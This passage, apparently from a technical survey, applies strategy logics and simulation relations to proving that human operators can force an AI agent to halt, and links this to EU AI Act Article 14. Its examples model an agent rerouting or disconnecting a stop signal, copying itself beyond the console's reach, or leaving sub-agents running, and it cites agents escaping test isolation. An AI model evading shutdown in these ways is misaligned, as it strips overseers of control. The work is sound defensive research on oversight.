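ATL with strategy contexts solves it with a new quantifier, ⟨·A·⟩, which chooses strategies for A and leaves the earlier choices of all other players in force. With ⟨·Aᵢ·⟩ as the inner quantifier, each client has to succeed against the one strategy the server has already chosen. Strategy contexts differ from irrevocable strategies in that a player named a second time gets a new strategy. The opening formula is therefore still true at r0 if both its quantifiers become ⟨·op·⟩.

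### Strategies as variables

Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman went further and introduced Strategy Logic, in which formulas refer to strategies by name. Their version covers only games in which two players take turns, and two players cannot use the same strategy. Fabio Mogavero, Aniello Murano and Moshe Vardi then defined a version for any number of players who move simultaneously, now usually called SL. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Reasoning About Strategies*. SL adds three constructs to linear-time temporal logic:

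- ∃x φ: there is a strategy x for which φ holds.
- ∀x φ: φ holds for every strategy x.
- (a, x) φ: φ holds when player a follows strategy x.

(Mogavero and colleagues write ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ and x for the two quantifiers, which are easy to confuse with those of ATL.) The formula ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted becomes

∃x ∀y (op, x)(agent, y) F halted,

"one stop procedure works against every agent policy". Exchanging the quantifiers gives

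∀y ∃x (op, x)(agent, y) F halted,

"for every agent policy, some stop procedure works".

These claims differ in the example of the two stop lines from the first section. At each step, the agent shuts one line at the same moment as op sends an order down one of them. The first claim is false because op cannot force a halt, and the second is true because the agent cannot prevent one. But an operator can act on the second claim only after learning the agent's policy, and has to learn it again after every update, so a stop button has to satisfy the first claim.

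With two players, ATL can already express both claims, since the second is just ⟦agent⟧F halted. SL adds something once there are three players. Let halting require a turned key as well as an order on the open line, and divide the two tasks between op1 and op2. Consider

∃x₁ ∀y ∃x₂ (op1, x₁)(agent, y)(op2, x₂) F halted,

which means that op1 has a fixed procedure and op2 can adapt to the agent's policy. If op1 turns the key and op2 picks the line, this is true: op1 always turns the key, and op2 picks the line that the agent leaves open. If op1 picks the line and op2 turns the key, it is false, because the agent's policy may shut every line that op1's procedure uses. The ATL claims "the two operators can force a halt" and "the agent cannot prevent a halt" do not show this difference. The first is false and the second true whichever way the operators divide the work.

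SL can also require two players to follow the same strategy. Suppose both operators have a red and a green button, and the agent halts if they press the same colour. They can then share one written procedure, such as "press red":

∃x ∀y (op1, x)(op2, x)(agent, y) F halted.

If the agent halts only when the operators press *different* colours, they can force a halt with separate strategies but not with a shared one. Swapping the colours on op2's console turns this system into the one that halts on matching colours. No ATL formula can distinguish the two, because the truth of an ATL formula doesn't depend on what the moves are called. In *Bisimulations for Logics of Strategies*, Belardinelli, Dima and Murano (2018) use a similar pair of models to prove that shared strategies make the logic more expressive.

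### What the extra power costs

Model checking for full SL is decidable but non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time it takes. For formulas with k alternations between ∃ and ∀, the problem is hard for k-fold exponential space. It is undecidable whether any system satisfies a given SL formula, so no general method can determine whether a set of SL requirements is consistent.

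Model checking and satisfiability are much easier in the one-goal fragment, SL[1G], where both are 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*. In this fragment, each block of quantifiers assigns a strategy to every player and then states a single temporal goal. All the stopping claims written in SL so far have this form. The gatekeeper requirement is outside the fragment because it states a separate goal for each supervisor under the same gatekeeper strategy.

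Mogavero and colleagues trace the difference to a property they call *behavioral*. In SL[1G], choosing a strategy under ∃ requires knowing only what the strategies under ∀ prescribe on the histories relevant to the choice. In full SL, the choice can depend on those strategies in full, including what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. An operator cannot learn this by watching the agent, so a true formula of full SL can describe an ability that nobody could use in practice.

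### Which claims survive abstraction

The two claims about stop procedures carry over in the same way as ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted and ⟦agent⟧F halted. The first carries over along an {op}-simulation, and the second along an {agent}-simulation in the opposite direction.

For SL as a whole, even alternating bisimulation is too weak. A counterexample adapted from Belardinelli and colleagues needs only one player. Op first logs an incident as serious or minor, and then either stops the agent or lets it run. The detailed model has a separate state for each log entry, with the same labels and the same moves. The smaller model merges the two states into one. The two models are bisimilar and satisfy the same ATL* formulas. Now consider the claim that one standing procedure x stops the agent after one log entry and lets it run after the other:

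∃x( ∃y (op, y)X (op, x)X halted ∧ ∃y (op, y)X (op, x)X ¬halted ).

In each half, op makes the first move according to y and then switches to x. This is true in the detailed model, because x can prescribe "stop" in one state and "let it run" in the other. It is false in the smaller model, which merges those two states, because both entries lead to the same history of states, after which x prescribes only one move.

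ATL with strategy contexts has a similar problem. According to Laroussinie, it can distinguish alternating-bisimilar models. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore find a stronger relation for each of several fragments.

| Logic | What it adds | Model checking | Relation that preserves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL* | | 2EXPTIME-complete | alternating bisimulation |
| SL[1G] without shared strategies | quantifiers in any order | 2EXPTIME-complete | matches each player's moves separately |
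| SL[1G] | shared strategies | 2EXPTIME-complete | also matches a move shared by several players with a single shared move |
| ATL* with strategy contexts | several goals under the same strategies | Tower-complete | matches any combination of moves at a state's partners with one move |
| SL | strategies chosen first and used later | Tower-complete | local isomorphism |

(Tower is the class of problems solvable within a tower of exponentials whose height may grow with the input.)

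The relation for SL[1G] without shared strategies requires a table of matching moves for each player and each pair of related states. Whenever all players use matching moves, the next states must also be related. Unlike in an alternating bisimulation, the answer to the agent's move cannot depend on what op has chosen, because the formula may quantify over the players in any order.

The fourth relation is far more restrictive. If a state v of one model has two partners, u₁ and u₂, in the other, then for any move of op at u₁ and any move of op at u₂, a single move at v must match both. In the incident example, no move at the merged state matches "stop" at one partner and "let it run" at the other, so the relation fails. An engineer can therefore merge two states only if op's choice there makes no difference that the logic can express. To see why, suppose op has moves m and m′ at u₁, and n is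 any move at u₂. Some move at v matches both m and n, and another matches both m′ and n. Against any fixed moves of the other players, the results of m and m′ are therefore both linked to the result of n, and satisfy the same formulas. The same argument applies to every other player, so this relation allows little abstraction of systems whose purpose is to give someone a choice.

The converse also holds for the two relations that belong to SL[1G], so if two models satisfy the same formulas of the fragment, the relation exists between them. The converse fails for strategy contexts, because the two incident models satisfy the same formulas of that logic but the relation does not exist between them. A failed check for strategy contexts therefore does not show whether the smaller model preserves the claim.

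### Claims about what the players will want to do

A safety argument sometimes relies on incentives, for example when an agent has the power to break a rule but would gain nothing by it. The standard concept for such arguments is Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player can profit by deviating alone. If γᵢ is the goal of player i, SL can state that an equilibrium exists:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (1, x₁) … (n, xₙ) ⋀ᵢ( (∃y (i, y) γᵢ) → γᵢ ).

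Each conjunct means that if player i could reach the goal by switching to some strategy y, player i already reaches it.

Abstraction can destroy this property. In *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance*, Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2018) construct a three-player game in which two agents each have their own goal and the third player, op, wants both agents to fail.

1. The agents each choose a or b. If they choose the same letter, the game ends and both fail.
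2. If they choose differently, op selects one agent to contest, and op and that agent each pick one of two values. The contested agent succeeds if the values differ. The other agent fails in any case.

In the detailed model, the state after the first round shows which agent chose which letter. If both agents plan to choose a and one switches to b, op contests the *other* agent, and the one that switched certainly fails. Neither agent gains by switching, so their plan is an equilibrium.

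The smaller model merges the two states in which the agents have chosen differently, so op's strategy must contest the same agent no matter which of them switched. That agent can profit by switching and then picking the value that op does not. If the game reaches the second round, either op or the contested agent can always gain by changing its value. The smaller model therefore has no equilibrium, although it is bisimilar to the detailed one. Gutierrez and colleagues add that the result also holds for alternating bisimulation, and that almost every model checker merges states in this way to save work.

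A claim that op can force a halt survives this merger, but a claim that op can deter the agents from breaking a rule may not. Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish, which the merged state no longer records.

Gutierrez and colleagues propose changing what a strategy can depend on. If a strategy depends on the sequence of all the players' moves instead of the sequence of states, op can tell from the moves who switched, even in the smaller model. Bisimilar models, which by their definition must have matching moves with the same names, then have the same equilibria. Bisimilar models also have the same equilibria if a strategy depends only on the sequence of labels, but then op cannot tell who switched in either model, and neither has an equilibrium. An engineer who uses the first option assumes that op has a reliable record of every player's moves. The second option requires only the labels,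 so it is the more cautious choice for an operator who has only a console.

### Comparing runs

SL can use one strategy in several situations, but it evaluates each resulting run separately, so it cannot express properties that compare runs, called hyperproperties. One example is that two operators with a shared procedure halt the agent at least as fast as they could with separate procedures. In 2023, Beutner and Finkbeiner proposed an extension of ATL* that names runs so that a formula can compare them. The extension can also require players to share a strategy. Model checking remains decidable, and their tool HyMASMC implements it for the full logic.

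In *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) show that two versions of SL, one for players who see only part of the state and one that compares runs, can encode each other as long as formulas do not nest strategy quantifiers inside temporal operators. The first can be encoded in the second because checking that a strategy is uniform involves comparing runs. To encode the second in the first, several copies of the system run side by side and each player sees only one copy. Model checking is undecidable for both logics, but the translations may let researchers transfer decidable special cases from one to the other.

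## What if the halt is only probable, or must come by a deadline?

In the example of the two stop lines, op sends an order down one line each round while the agent simultaneously shuts one, so op has no deterministic strategy that forces a halt.

If op tosses a fair coin to choose the line in each round, the order gets through with probability 1/2 per round, whatever the agent does. Ten rounds in a row fail with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, and the probability that no halt ever comes is zero. A biased coin would be worse, because the agent could shut the line that op chooses more often. No other method does better, because the agent can also choose by a fair coin, which limits op to 1/2 per round.

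The coin helps only if the agent has to choose before it learns the result, so the agent must not be able to predict the console's random number generator.

### Sure, almost sure, and nearly sure

Once strategies may use chance, "op can force a halt" can mean several things:

- **Sure:** every run reaches a halt. This is the guarantee of ordinary ATL.
- **Almost sure:** a halt comes with probability 1, although some runs may never reach one. The coin gives op this guarantee.
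- **Threshold:** a halt comes with probability at least α, for some stated α.

A player may also be able to guarantee success with any probability below 1, but not with probability 1. *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (Zhang and Pang, 2010) gives a small game with this property, which can be translated into a stop mechanism with a signal and an override. In each round, the agent either guards the signal line or leaves it open.

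| op | agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| signal | line open | halted |
| signal | line guarded | next round |
| override | line guarded | halted |
| override | line open | console disconnected for good |

If op uses the override with a small probability ε in each round and the signal otherwise, the agent does best by leaving the line open, and op then halts it with probability 1 − ε. Op can make ε as small as it likes, but not zero, because an agent that always guards the line would then never halt. Op can't guarantee probability 1 by remembering earlier rounds either, because if it ever uses the override with positive probability, the agent can leave the line open in that round.

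A small ε also delays the halt, since an agent that guards the line keeps running for 1/ε rounds on average. If op has only k rounds, it can guarantee a halt with probability at most k/(k + 1).

| Rounds allowed | Two lines | Signal and override |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1023/1024 | 10/11 |
| no limit | 1 | any value below 1 |

### Probabilistic ATL

Probabilistic ATL (PATL) attaches a threshold to each strategic quantifier. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^(≥α) ψ means that A has strategies under which ψ holds with probability at least α, whatever the other players do. A strategy now returns a probability for each available move. A combination of moves may also lead to several next states with given probabilities, so the model can include a random fault without an extra player. PATL can limit the number of steps as well. For the two lines,

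⟨⟨op⟩⟩^(≥1023/1024) F^(≤10) halted

is true.

Randomised strategies restore a form of determinacy to games with simultaneous moves. If p is the highest probability of ψ that A can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, then A's opponents can guarantee ¬ψ with probability 1 − p, or come arbitrarily close. Algorithms approximate these probabilities by working backwards, as ATL checkers do, but at each state they solve a small game given by a table of payoffs instead of looking for a single winning move.

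Zhang and Pang treat a coalition as one player, which assumes that two operators in a coalition share a source of randomness. Suppose an order counts only if both operators send it down the same line. They succeed with probability 1/2 per round if they share a coin that the agent cannot see, but with separate coins they can guarantee at most 1/4.

### Matching mixtures of moves

The coin suggests a much simpler model of the two-line stop, with a running state R and a halted state H. At R, op's only move leads to H with probability 1/2 and back to R otherwise. The agent's moves have no effect. We write r and h for the corresponding states of the two-line system.

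Ordinary alternating simulation cannot justify this model, because it would have to match op's move at R with one of the two lines. If the agent shuts that line, the system is certain to stay at r. Only tossing a coin to choose between the lines reproduces the even chance. Probabilistic alternating simulation therefore uses the same four-step condition, ∀a ∃a′ ∀b′ ∃b, but lets each of the four choices be a mixture of moves.

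Each round now produces two probability distributions, one in each model, and the definition has to extend the relation S from states to distributions. Two distributions are related if one can divide the probability of each state in the first among its partners in the second so that the totals agree on both sides. In their 2019 paper, Zhang and Pang illustrate this with two states of probability 1/2 and three of probability 1/3, where s₁ is related to t₁ and t₂, and s₂ to t₂ and t₃:

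| | t₁ (1/3) | t₂ (1/3) | t₃ (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ (1/2) | 1/3 | 1/6 | not related |
| s₂ (1/2) | not related | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Each row sums to 1/2 and each column to 1/3, so the two distributions are related. In the stop example, half the probability goes to (H, h) and half to (R, r).

The agent's replies may also need to be randomized. Suppose that in the interlocked system, a stop order given at r0 while the agent works halts the agent at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to p. The three-state model has no randomness, but its agent can reply with "allow" with probability 0.9 and "delay" with probability 0.1. The simulation still exists, and the sure guarantee of a halt within two steps still holds. An abstract model may therefore treat a random fault as a choice by the agent, which is the cautious assumption.

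Zhang and Pang also define a weaker relation, forward simulation, which pairs a state of the abstract model with a distribution over concrete states. It applies when two models make the same random choice at different times. Suppose that as soon as op gives an order, the concrete system determines with equal probability whether it will succeed or fail, while the abstract model does so one step later. The abstract state "order given" then matches an even mixture of the concrete states "will succeed" and "will fail", though it matches neither alone.

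### Which probabilistic claims carry over

According to the main theorem of the 2010 paper, forward simulation, and therefore also the stronger relation, preserves formulas in which negation applies only to atomic propositions and the thresholds are lower bounds:

- For "next" and for "until" with a step limit, the threshold may be "at least α" or "more than α".
- For "until" without a step limit, which includes "eventually", it has to be "more than α".

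The difference comes from the proof, which shows only that A does well enough against the opponents' best strategy. With a step limit, A also has a single strategy that achieves the same probability whatever the opponents do. Without a limit, A may only come arbitrarily close to that probability, as with the signal and the override. So if op can halt the agent with probability 1 in the abstract model, the theorem guarantees that op can meet every probability threshold below 1 in the concrete system, but not 1 itself.

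A bounded claim closes this gap for the two lines. By the theorem, op can halt the agent at the next step from r with probability at least 1/2. The system stays at r until the agent halts, so op can keep trying. The probability that n attempts all fail is at most (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the agent eventually halts with probability 1.

The theorem as stated also allows quantifiers for smaller coalitions, including the empty one, and here the delegate button is a counterexample. The {op}-simulation from the three-state model to the system with that button still exists when players may mix their moves. The formula

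⟨⟨∅⟩⟩^(≥1) X ⟨⟨op⟩⟩^(≥1) F^(≤2) halted

is in the stated fragment and true at R. It is false at r0, where op may press the button and lose the ability to force a halt. The proof covers only those strategies of op that match a strategy in the abstract model, so it misses the extra move. The theorem is safe if every quantifier names A. For a formula that names several coalitions, a single relation again has to be a simulation for each of them.

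The 2019 paper adds a converse with a logic in which one state simulates another if and only if it satisfies every formula the other satisfies. PATL formulas describe single states, whereas the new formulas describe distributions. For example, one new formula holds when op can make the next state "halted" with probability 1/2 and "paused" with probability 1/2. Two separate PATL thresholds do not express this. Suppose one move of op halts the agent half the time, another pauses it half the time, and each otherwise has no effect. Op can meet either threshold alone, but no mixture of the two moves meets both.

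Zhang and Pang extend the logic with fixed points, and the exact fit remains. But the extended logic cannot express "eventually with probability 1", because its fixed points cover only what a player achieves in finitely many steps. After n tosses, the probability that the coin has halted the agent is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is always less than 1.

### A rocket engine with a cut-off

Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, applied PATL to the decision to disengage the engine of Perun, a suborbital rocket built by the Polish company SpaceForest. In the model, the rocket's control system chooses at each time step whether to continue or to disengage the engine. The probabilities come from counting transitions in test flights and simulated flights. A state is "good" if the rocket is close enough to its planned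 trajectory, for example within the equivalent of about 500 metres.

One claim they checked is that the rocket can ensure, with probability at least α, that it is in a good state whenever the engine is disengaged. The table gives the results for the model in which the control system knows the exact state.

| Time step | States | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1,102 | true | true | false |
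| 0.5 s | 2,209 | true | false | false |
| 0.2 s | 5,602 | true | true | false |
| 0.1 s | 11,210 | true | false | false |

At α = 0.5, every refinement of the time step changes the verdict. No simulation relation links the four models, so no theorem determines which verdict applies to the rocket. When the control system receives only sensor readings rounded to whole numbers, the claim is false at 0.5 for every time step. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the checks took between half an hour and just over an hour. At the same time step, the checks for another claim, that the rocket can finish its mission in a good state, exceeded the four-hour limit.

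Kurpiewski and colleagues also checked a version without probabilities, in which the claim is true at every time step. This is puzzling, because a property that holds on every run also holds with probability 1. If the two versions have the same transitions, the one without probabilities must let the rocket choose among outcomes that in reality depend on the weather. The result would then show only that a good outcome is possible. The probabilistic versions avoid this problem, but they treat the weather as chance and include no opponent, so their thresholds do not apply to an agent that resists being stopped.

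### Counting steps

"Eventually" sets no limit on how long a halt may take, but ATL can express a limit by nesting. The earlier formula for a halt within two steps, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X(halted ∨ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X halted), belongs to the {op}-fragment, so the two-step bound of the three-state model carries over to the interlocked system. This is because Lemma 1 matches runs position by position, so a halt at the second step of one run corresponds to a halt at the second step of the other.

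This fails if the abstraction merges several steps into one. Suppose a real stop order passes through fifty relays, one per step, and the model represents them all by the single state P. The model halts two steps after the order and the real system after fifty-one. No {op}-simulation exists, because P leads to H at the next step and the first relay does not lead to h. An engineer can respond in three ways:

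- **Use a weaker relation** in which one abstract step may stand for several concrete ones. Such a relation can preserve ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted if it rules out endless delays, but it does not preserve step bounds. If each abstract step stands for at most m concrete steps, a bound of k becomes k · m.
- **Let the agent stay at P** for as long as it likes. The simulation then exists, but the agent can stay there forever, so the model no longer proves that op can force a halt.
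- **Keep the count in the model**, with one pending state for each relay. The exact bound carries over, but the model is larger.

### Deadlines in seconds

A bound on steps gives a bound on time only if each step has a known maximum length. In the rocket models, two steps last two seconds at the coarsest setting and 0.2 seconds at the finest. Timed ATL measures time directly. *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (Jensen, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for games on a graph of locations with real-valued clocks. Each edge belongs to one player, who decides when to take it. An edge may require certain clock values and may reset clocks. A location may have an invariant, a condition on the clocks that limits how long the system can stay there.

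To state a deadline, a formula starts a fresh clock z at zero and limits its value. "Op can force a halt within five seconds" is

z. ⟨⟨op⟩⟩((z ≤ 5) U halted).

Suppose a stop order leads to a pending location, and the only edge from there to "halted" belongs to the agent. Without an invariant, the agent can wait forever. If a hardware timer limits the pending phase to two seconds, the agent must take the edge by then, so op can force a halt within two seconds of the order. In an example from the paper, a player can guarantee that the system reaches its goal, but not in less than five time units.

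Real-valued time also allows Zeno runs, in which infinitely many actions happen in a finite time. Jensen and colleagues permit them for the coalition and for its opponents. In a direct translation of the interlocked system, the agent could reroute and restore the signal infinitely often without any time passing, and op's order would never take effect. The claim ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted would then be false because of behaviour that no real machine could produce. Requiring at least a millisecond between the agent's switches removes these runs. The opposite and more dangerous error is to conclude that op can prevent an event due at five seconds when op could do so only by acting infinitely often before then. Claims that something never happens therefore need a check that op's strategy lets time pass.

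Clocks have infinitely many possible values, so the algorithm groups them into zones, sets defined by limits on the clocks and on the differences between them. It builds a graph of subproblems, each of which is to find where a given subformula is true within a given location and zone. It creates subproblems only as needed and stops once it has determined the answer for the initial state. Earlier tools saved work by merging a subproblem into another whose zone contained its own. The new method immediately enlarges every zone to everything the location's invariant allows, which leaves one subproblem for each location and subformula. This may make the algorithm explore some states unnecessarily, but it doesn't change the answer.

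Jensen and colleagues implemented the method in the model checker UPPAAL and report that it is almost a hundred times faster than the version without merging. It also outperforms UPPAAL TIGA, an established tool for timed games that handles only part of timed ATL. Adding the same idea to TIGA made it almost ten times faster.

This kind of abstraction speeds up checking a single model but does not relate one model to another. A deadline carries over from an abstract model to a real system only if the matching condition covers delays as well as moves. The abstract model may give the agent more time than it really has, but not less. If the model allows a pending phase of three seconds and the real timer allows two, "within three seconds" is still true of the real system. If the model allows only one second, "within one second" may be false of the real system.

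## How could "human operators can always force a halt" be certified?

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring that human operators can always force a halt. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or an equivalent means that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

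This duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. This was partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duty may not cover many AI agents, because most count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

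Perez notes that the wording does not settle who has the authority to order a stop or when, which states are safe, how to deal with a system that evades the stop, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Overseers also need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can observe whether overseers detect errors and intervene. One item on their sample checklist is whether the system has a stop button. The unguarded system from the first section would pass that item, even though its agent can disconnect the button. Observing overseers would not reliably expose the problem either, because the agent might not disconnect the button during the trial.

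### From the sentence to a formula

Article 14 refers to "natural persons" without specifying whether each of them must be able to stop the system alone. It normally requires at least two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for stopping, which suggests that one person should be enough. The formula ⟨⟨op1⟩⟩F halted is true only if the first operator can force a halt whatever the other players do, including the second operator. If op2's console has a button that cancels stop orders, the formula is false however harmless the agent is. To give each operator the power to halt the agent alone, the designer has to remove that button or make it work only when both operators press it.

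"Always" can be formalised as ∀G, which covers the operators' own mistakes, or as ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G, which does not. The text favours ∀G because its provisions allow for operator mistakes. Oversight has to be possible throughout the period of use and address "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and overseers have to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

The overseers must be "enabled" to interrupt the system, and legal scholars read this as an ability, although the phrase "allows the system to come to a halt" could mean only that a halt is possible. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly defines an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in every decision. On this reading the formula needs ⟨⟨op⟩⟩.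 The weaker claim that the agent cannot prevent a halt would also be true of the two-line stop, where op has to guess which line is open.

"Halted" needs the most care. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a shutdown state that the system cannot leave. That is too strict for a machine that its operators may want to restart, so the formula should require only that op can *keep* it halted and safe:

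⟨⟨op⟩⟩G (halted ∧ safe).

Op must then be able to reach a state where this is true. The similar ATL* formula ⟨⟨op⟩⟩FG (halted ∧ safe) is weaker. Suppose a paused agent can restart itself once, at any time, after which it halts for good. Every run ends in a permanent halt, so the ATL* formula is true. But if the agent stays paused, op never reaches a state where the halt is certain to last.

An agent may also have started other agents, so "halted" should mean that the agent and everything it started have stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers the danger that sub-agents keep running after the orchestrator, the agent that assigns them work, has stopped. *Human Control* (2023) separates an agent's decision to obey a shutdown command from the shutdown itself because the agent may have created sub-agents that do not obey.

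*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a shutdown signal pass from the orchestrator to its sub-agents, and that platforms limit how many sub-agents may run and for how long. Both limits also help with verification. Capping the number of sub-agents helps keep the model finite. The time limit ensures that orphaned sub-agents stop even if they ignore the signal, but only if they cannot start successors. Otherwise, each could start a new one before its own time runs out.

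A halt may sometimes do harm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires shutdown only in specified circumstances C, and "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for such exceptions. The formula would then have C → … after ∀G. This can create a loophole. Suppose C excludes the times when a surgical robot is making a cut, and the agent decides when to cut. If it starts each cut as the last one ends, C never holds, and the formula is true even if op can never halt the robot. To close the loophole, the certificate has to show that op can always force a return to C within some number of steps. The engineer can then drop C from the formula and add those steps to the deadline.

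Article 14 sets no deadline, and without one, an agent that resists for a year and then halts would satisfy the formula. *Quantifying stability* acknowledges that its definition allows temporary resistance. A regulator or a technical standard therefore has to specify a number of steps k and a maximum length for each step.

Which strategies count depends on what the operators can see, which the formula does not specify. The engineer therefore has to record what the console shows and admit only uniform strategies. Two people who both count as "in the loop" may see very different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an agent's high-level plan and so cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single action.

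With these choices, the requirement for one operator becomes

∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F^(≤k) ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G (halted ∧ safe).

In words, from every state the system can reach, op can bring it to a state within k steps where op can keep it halted and safe. If h counts as safe, this is true at r0 in the interlocked system for k = 2 and false for k = 1.

For two operators who must each be able to halt the agent alone, let κ stand for ⟨⟨op1, op2⟩⟩G (halted ∧ safe). The formula is then

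∀G (⟨⟨op1⟩⟩F^(≤k) κ ∧ ⟨⟨op2⟩⟩F^(≤k) κ).

The inner quantifier names both operators so that either of them may have a restart button. The agent still cannot restart itself if both operators want it to stay halted.

### The chain of obligations

To certify the formula for one operator, an engineer has to meet five obligations.

| Obligation | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| Write an implementation model, a game that gives the agent every move its permissions and hardware leave open | inspection of the system |
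| Show that the formula is true in a smaller abstract model | theorem, by model checking |
| Give a single relation from the abstract model to the implementation model that is both an ∅-simulation and an {op}-simulation | theorem, by a check of each pair |
| Give op a strategy that depends only on what the console shows, as a procedure people can follow | theorem that it works in the model, trials to show that people can follow it |
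| Show that the implementation model covers the deployed system | empirical evidence |

The implementation model must include every move that the agent's credentials, network connections and devices allow, not just the moves it is expected to make. Suppose an engineer leaves "reroute" out of the model of the unguarded system because the agent has never rerouted its stop signal. In that model, a stop order at r0 can lead only to h, so the formula is true at r0 even for k = 1, and the engineer certifies a stop that the agent can disable.

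For the interlocked system, the operator's procedure is simply "order a stop", which works even if the console shows only "running".

If the deployed system were a game with a known table of moves, the last obligation would be another joint simulation, from the implementation model to that game. The two relations could then be combined into one that relates an abstract state to a real state whenever some state of the implementation model is related to both. Each of op's moves would have a match in the implementation model, which would have a match in the real system, and the agent's replies would translate back through the implementation model. The formula would therefore carry over from the abstract model to the real system.

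But nobody has such a table for a real computer in a real building. The engineer has to gather evidence for two different claims:

- *Op's moves work as modelled.* Drills can test this. Each successful drill confirms one move in one situation.
- *The agent has no moves beyond those in the model.* A security test can refute this by finding one, but no number of failed attempts can prove it.

No published work appears to have verified the shutdown or human oversight of an AI system in ATL or a strategy logic. The nearest example may be *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (2023), which uses ATL* for a protocol between AI agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known work that connects this kind of model checking for negotiation protocols to agents built on language models. Its own framework instead checks individual messages at run time, to be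 light enough for a live system.

Existing formal work on shutdown mostly concerns what an agent will choose to do. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI can act on its own or ask, and the human can trust it or oversee it. Under the strictest version of the protocol, the system shuts down if the AI asks and the human oversees. If the AI acts without asking, its action goes ahead whatever the human does. In ATL terms, the human therefore cannot force a shutdown at the next step. The paper analyses the rewards that make asking worthwhile for the AI. *Human Control* counts a shutdown problem as solved if the expected benefit to the human is not negative. Both papers can help engineers design agents that accept a halt, but neither shows that operators can force one.

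### A move that the model leaves out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents under test that year got around controls meant to isolate them and reached systems outside their intended environment. A game built from the intended permissions would not have included that move. The claim "the agents never leave the test environment" could have been true in that game and provable in every abstraction of it, but false of the real system.

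Whether a halting claim holds can depend on a move that the model omits. In the stop signal example, suppose the real agent can also make the move "copy" at r0, which starts a second instance on a machine that the console cannot reach.

| State | op | agent | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | any | copy | c |
| c: the copy is running | any | any | c |

If the implementation model omits these rows, every formal check succeeds even though op cannot force a halt in the real system. The formula is true in the three-state model, and the joint simulation to the four-state model exists.

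Once the engineer adds the rows, the simulation check fails. Stop orders have no effect at c, so c has no abstract partner, just like the state d behind the delegate button. Here the agent can move the system to c by itself, so the algorithm removes (R, r0) and then (R, r1). Alternating simulation reliably detects a dangerous move if the move is in the model, but finding the move is a matter for security research.

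A cautious modeller can make the certificate depend less on finding every flaw. Written permissions describe what the agent should be able to do, but a software error may allow more. The model can therefore give the agent a move through every software barrier it can reach, as if each already had a flaw. If op can still force a halt, the certificate depends only on the remaining barriers, such as a power switch with no connection to the agent's network. Many systems will fail a test this strict.

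*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) runs into the same difficulty from another direction. The proposal is to give an AI the goal of shutting itself down and to place the button outside an inner sandbox. An AI able to break out would then press the button before it became dangerous. The paper offers an informal proof and lists what it assumes:

- The designers have anticipated every dangerous capability.
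- Capabilities do not make large sudden jumps.
- The AI pursues the goal correctly and presses the button at once.
- People stop building stronger AI when that happens.

The proof takes a few lines, and almost all the difficulty is in the assumptions. A halting certificate does not require the AI to have any particular goal, but whoever writes it must still anticipate what the AI can do.

### Whether anyone presses the button

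The formula describes an ability and can be true of a system that nobody ever stops. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk sufficiently. Perez describes a case in which people had the ability to stop a machine but did not use it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

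Perez also had two language models independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Of the 1,213 incidents he retained, about eighty percent involved no stop. This may overstate how rarely people intervene, because an incident that someone stops early may do no harm and never enter such a collection. Where a stop was possible but absent, he found that the gap was usually legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. For physical harms and agentic systems, it was mostly a lack of technical capacity to stop. A halting certificate addresses only the technical gap.

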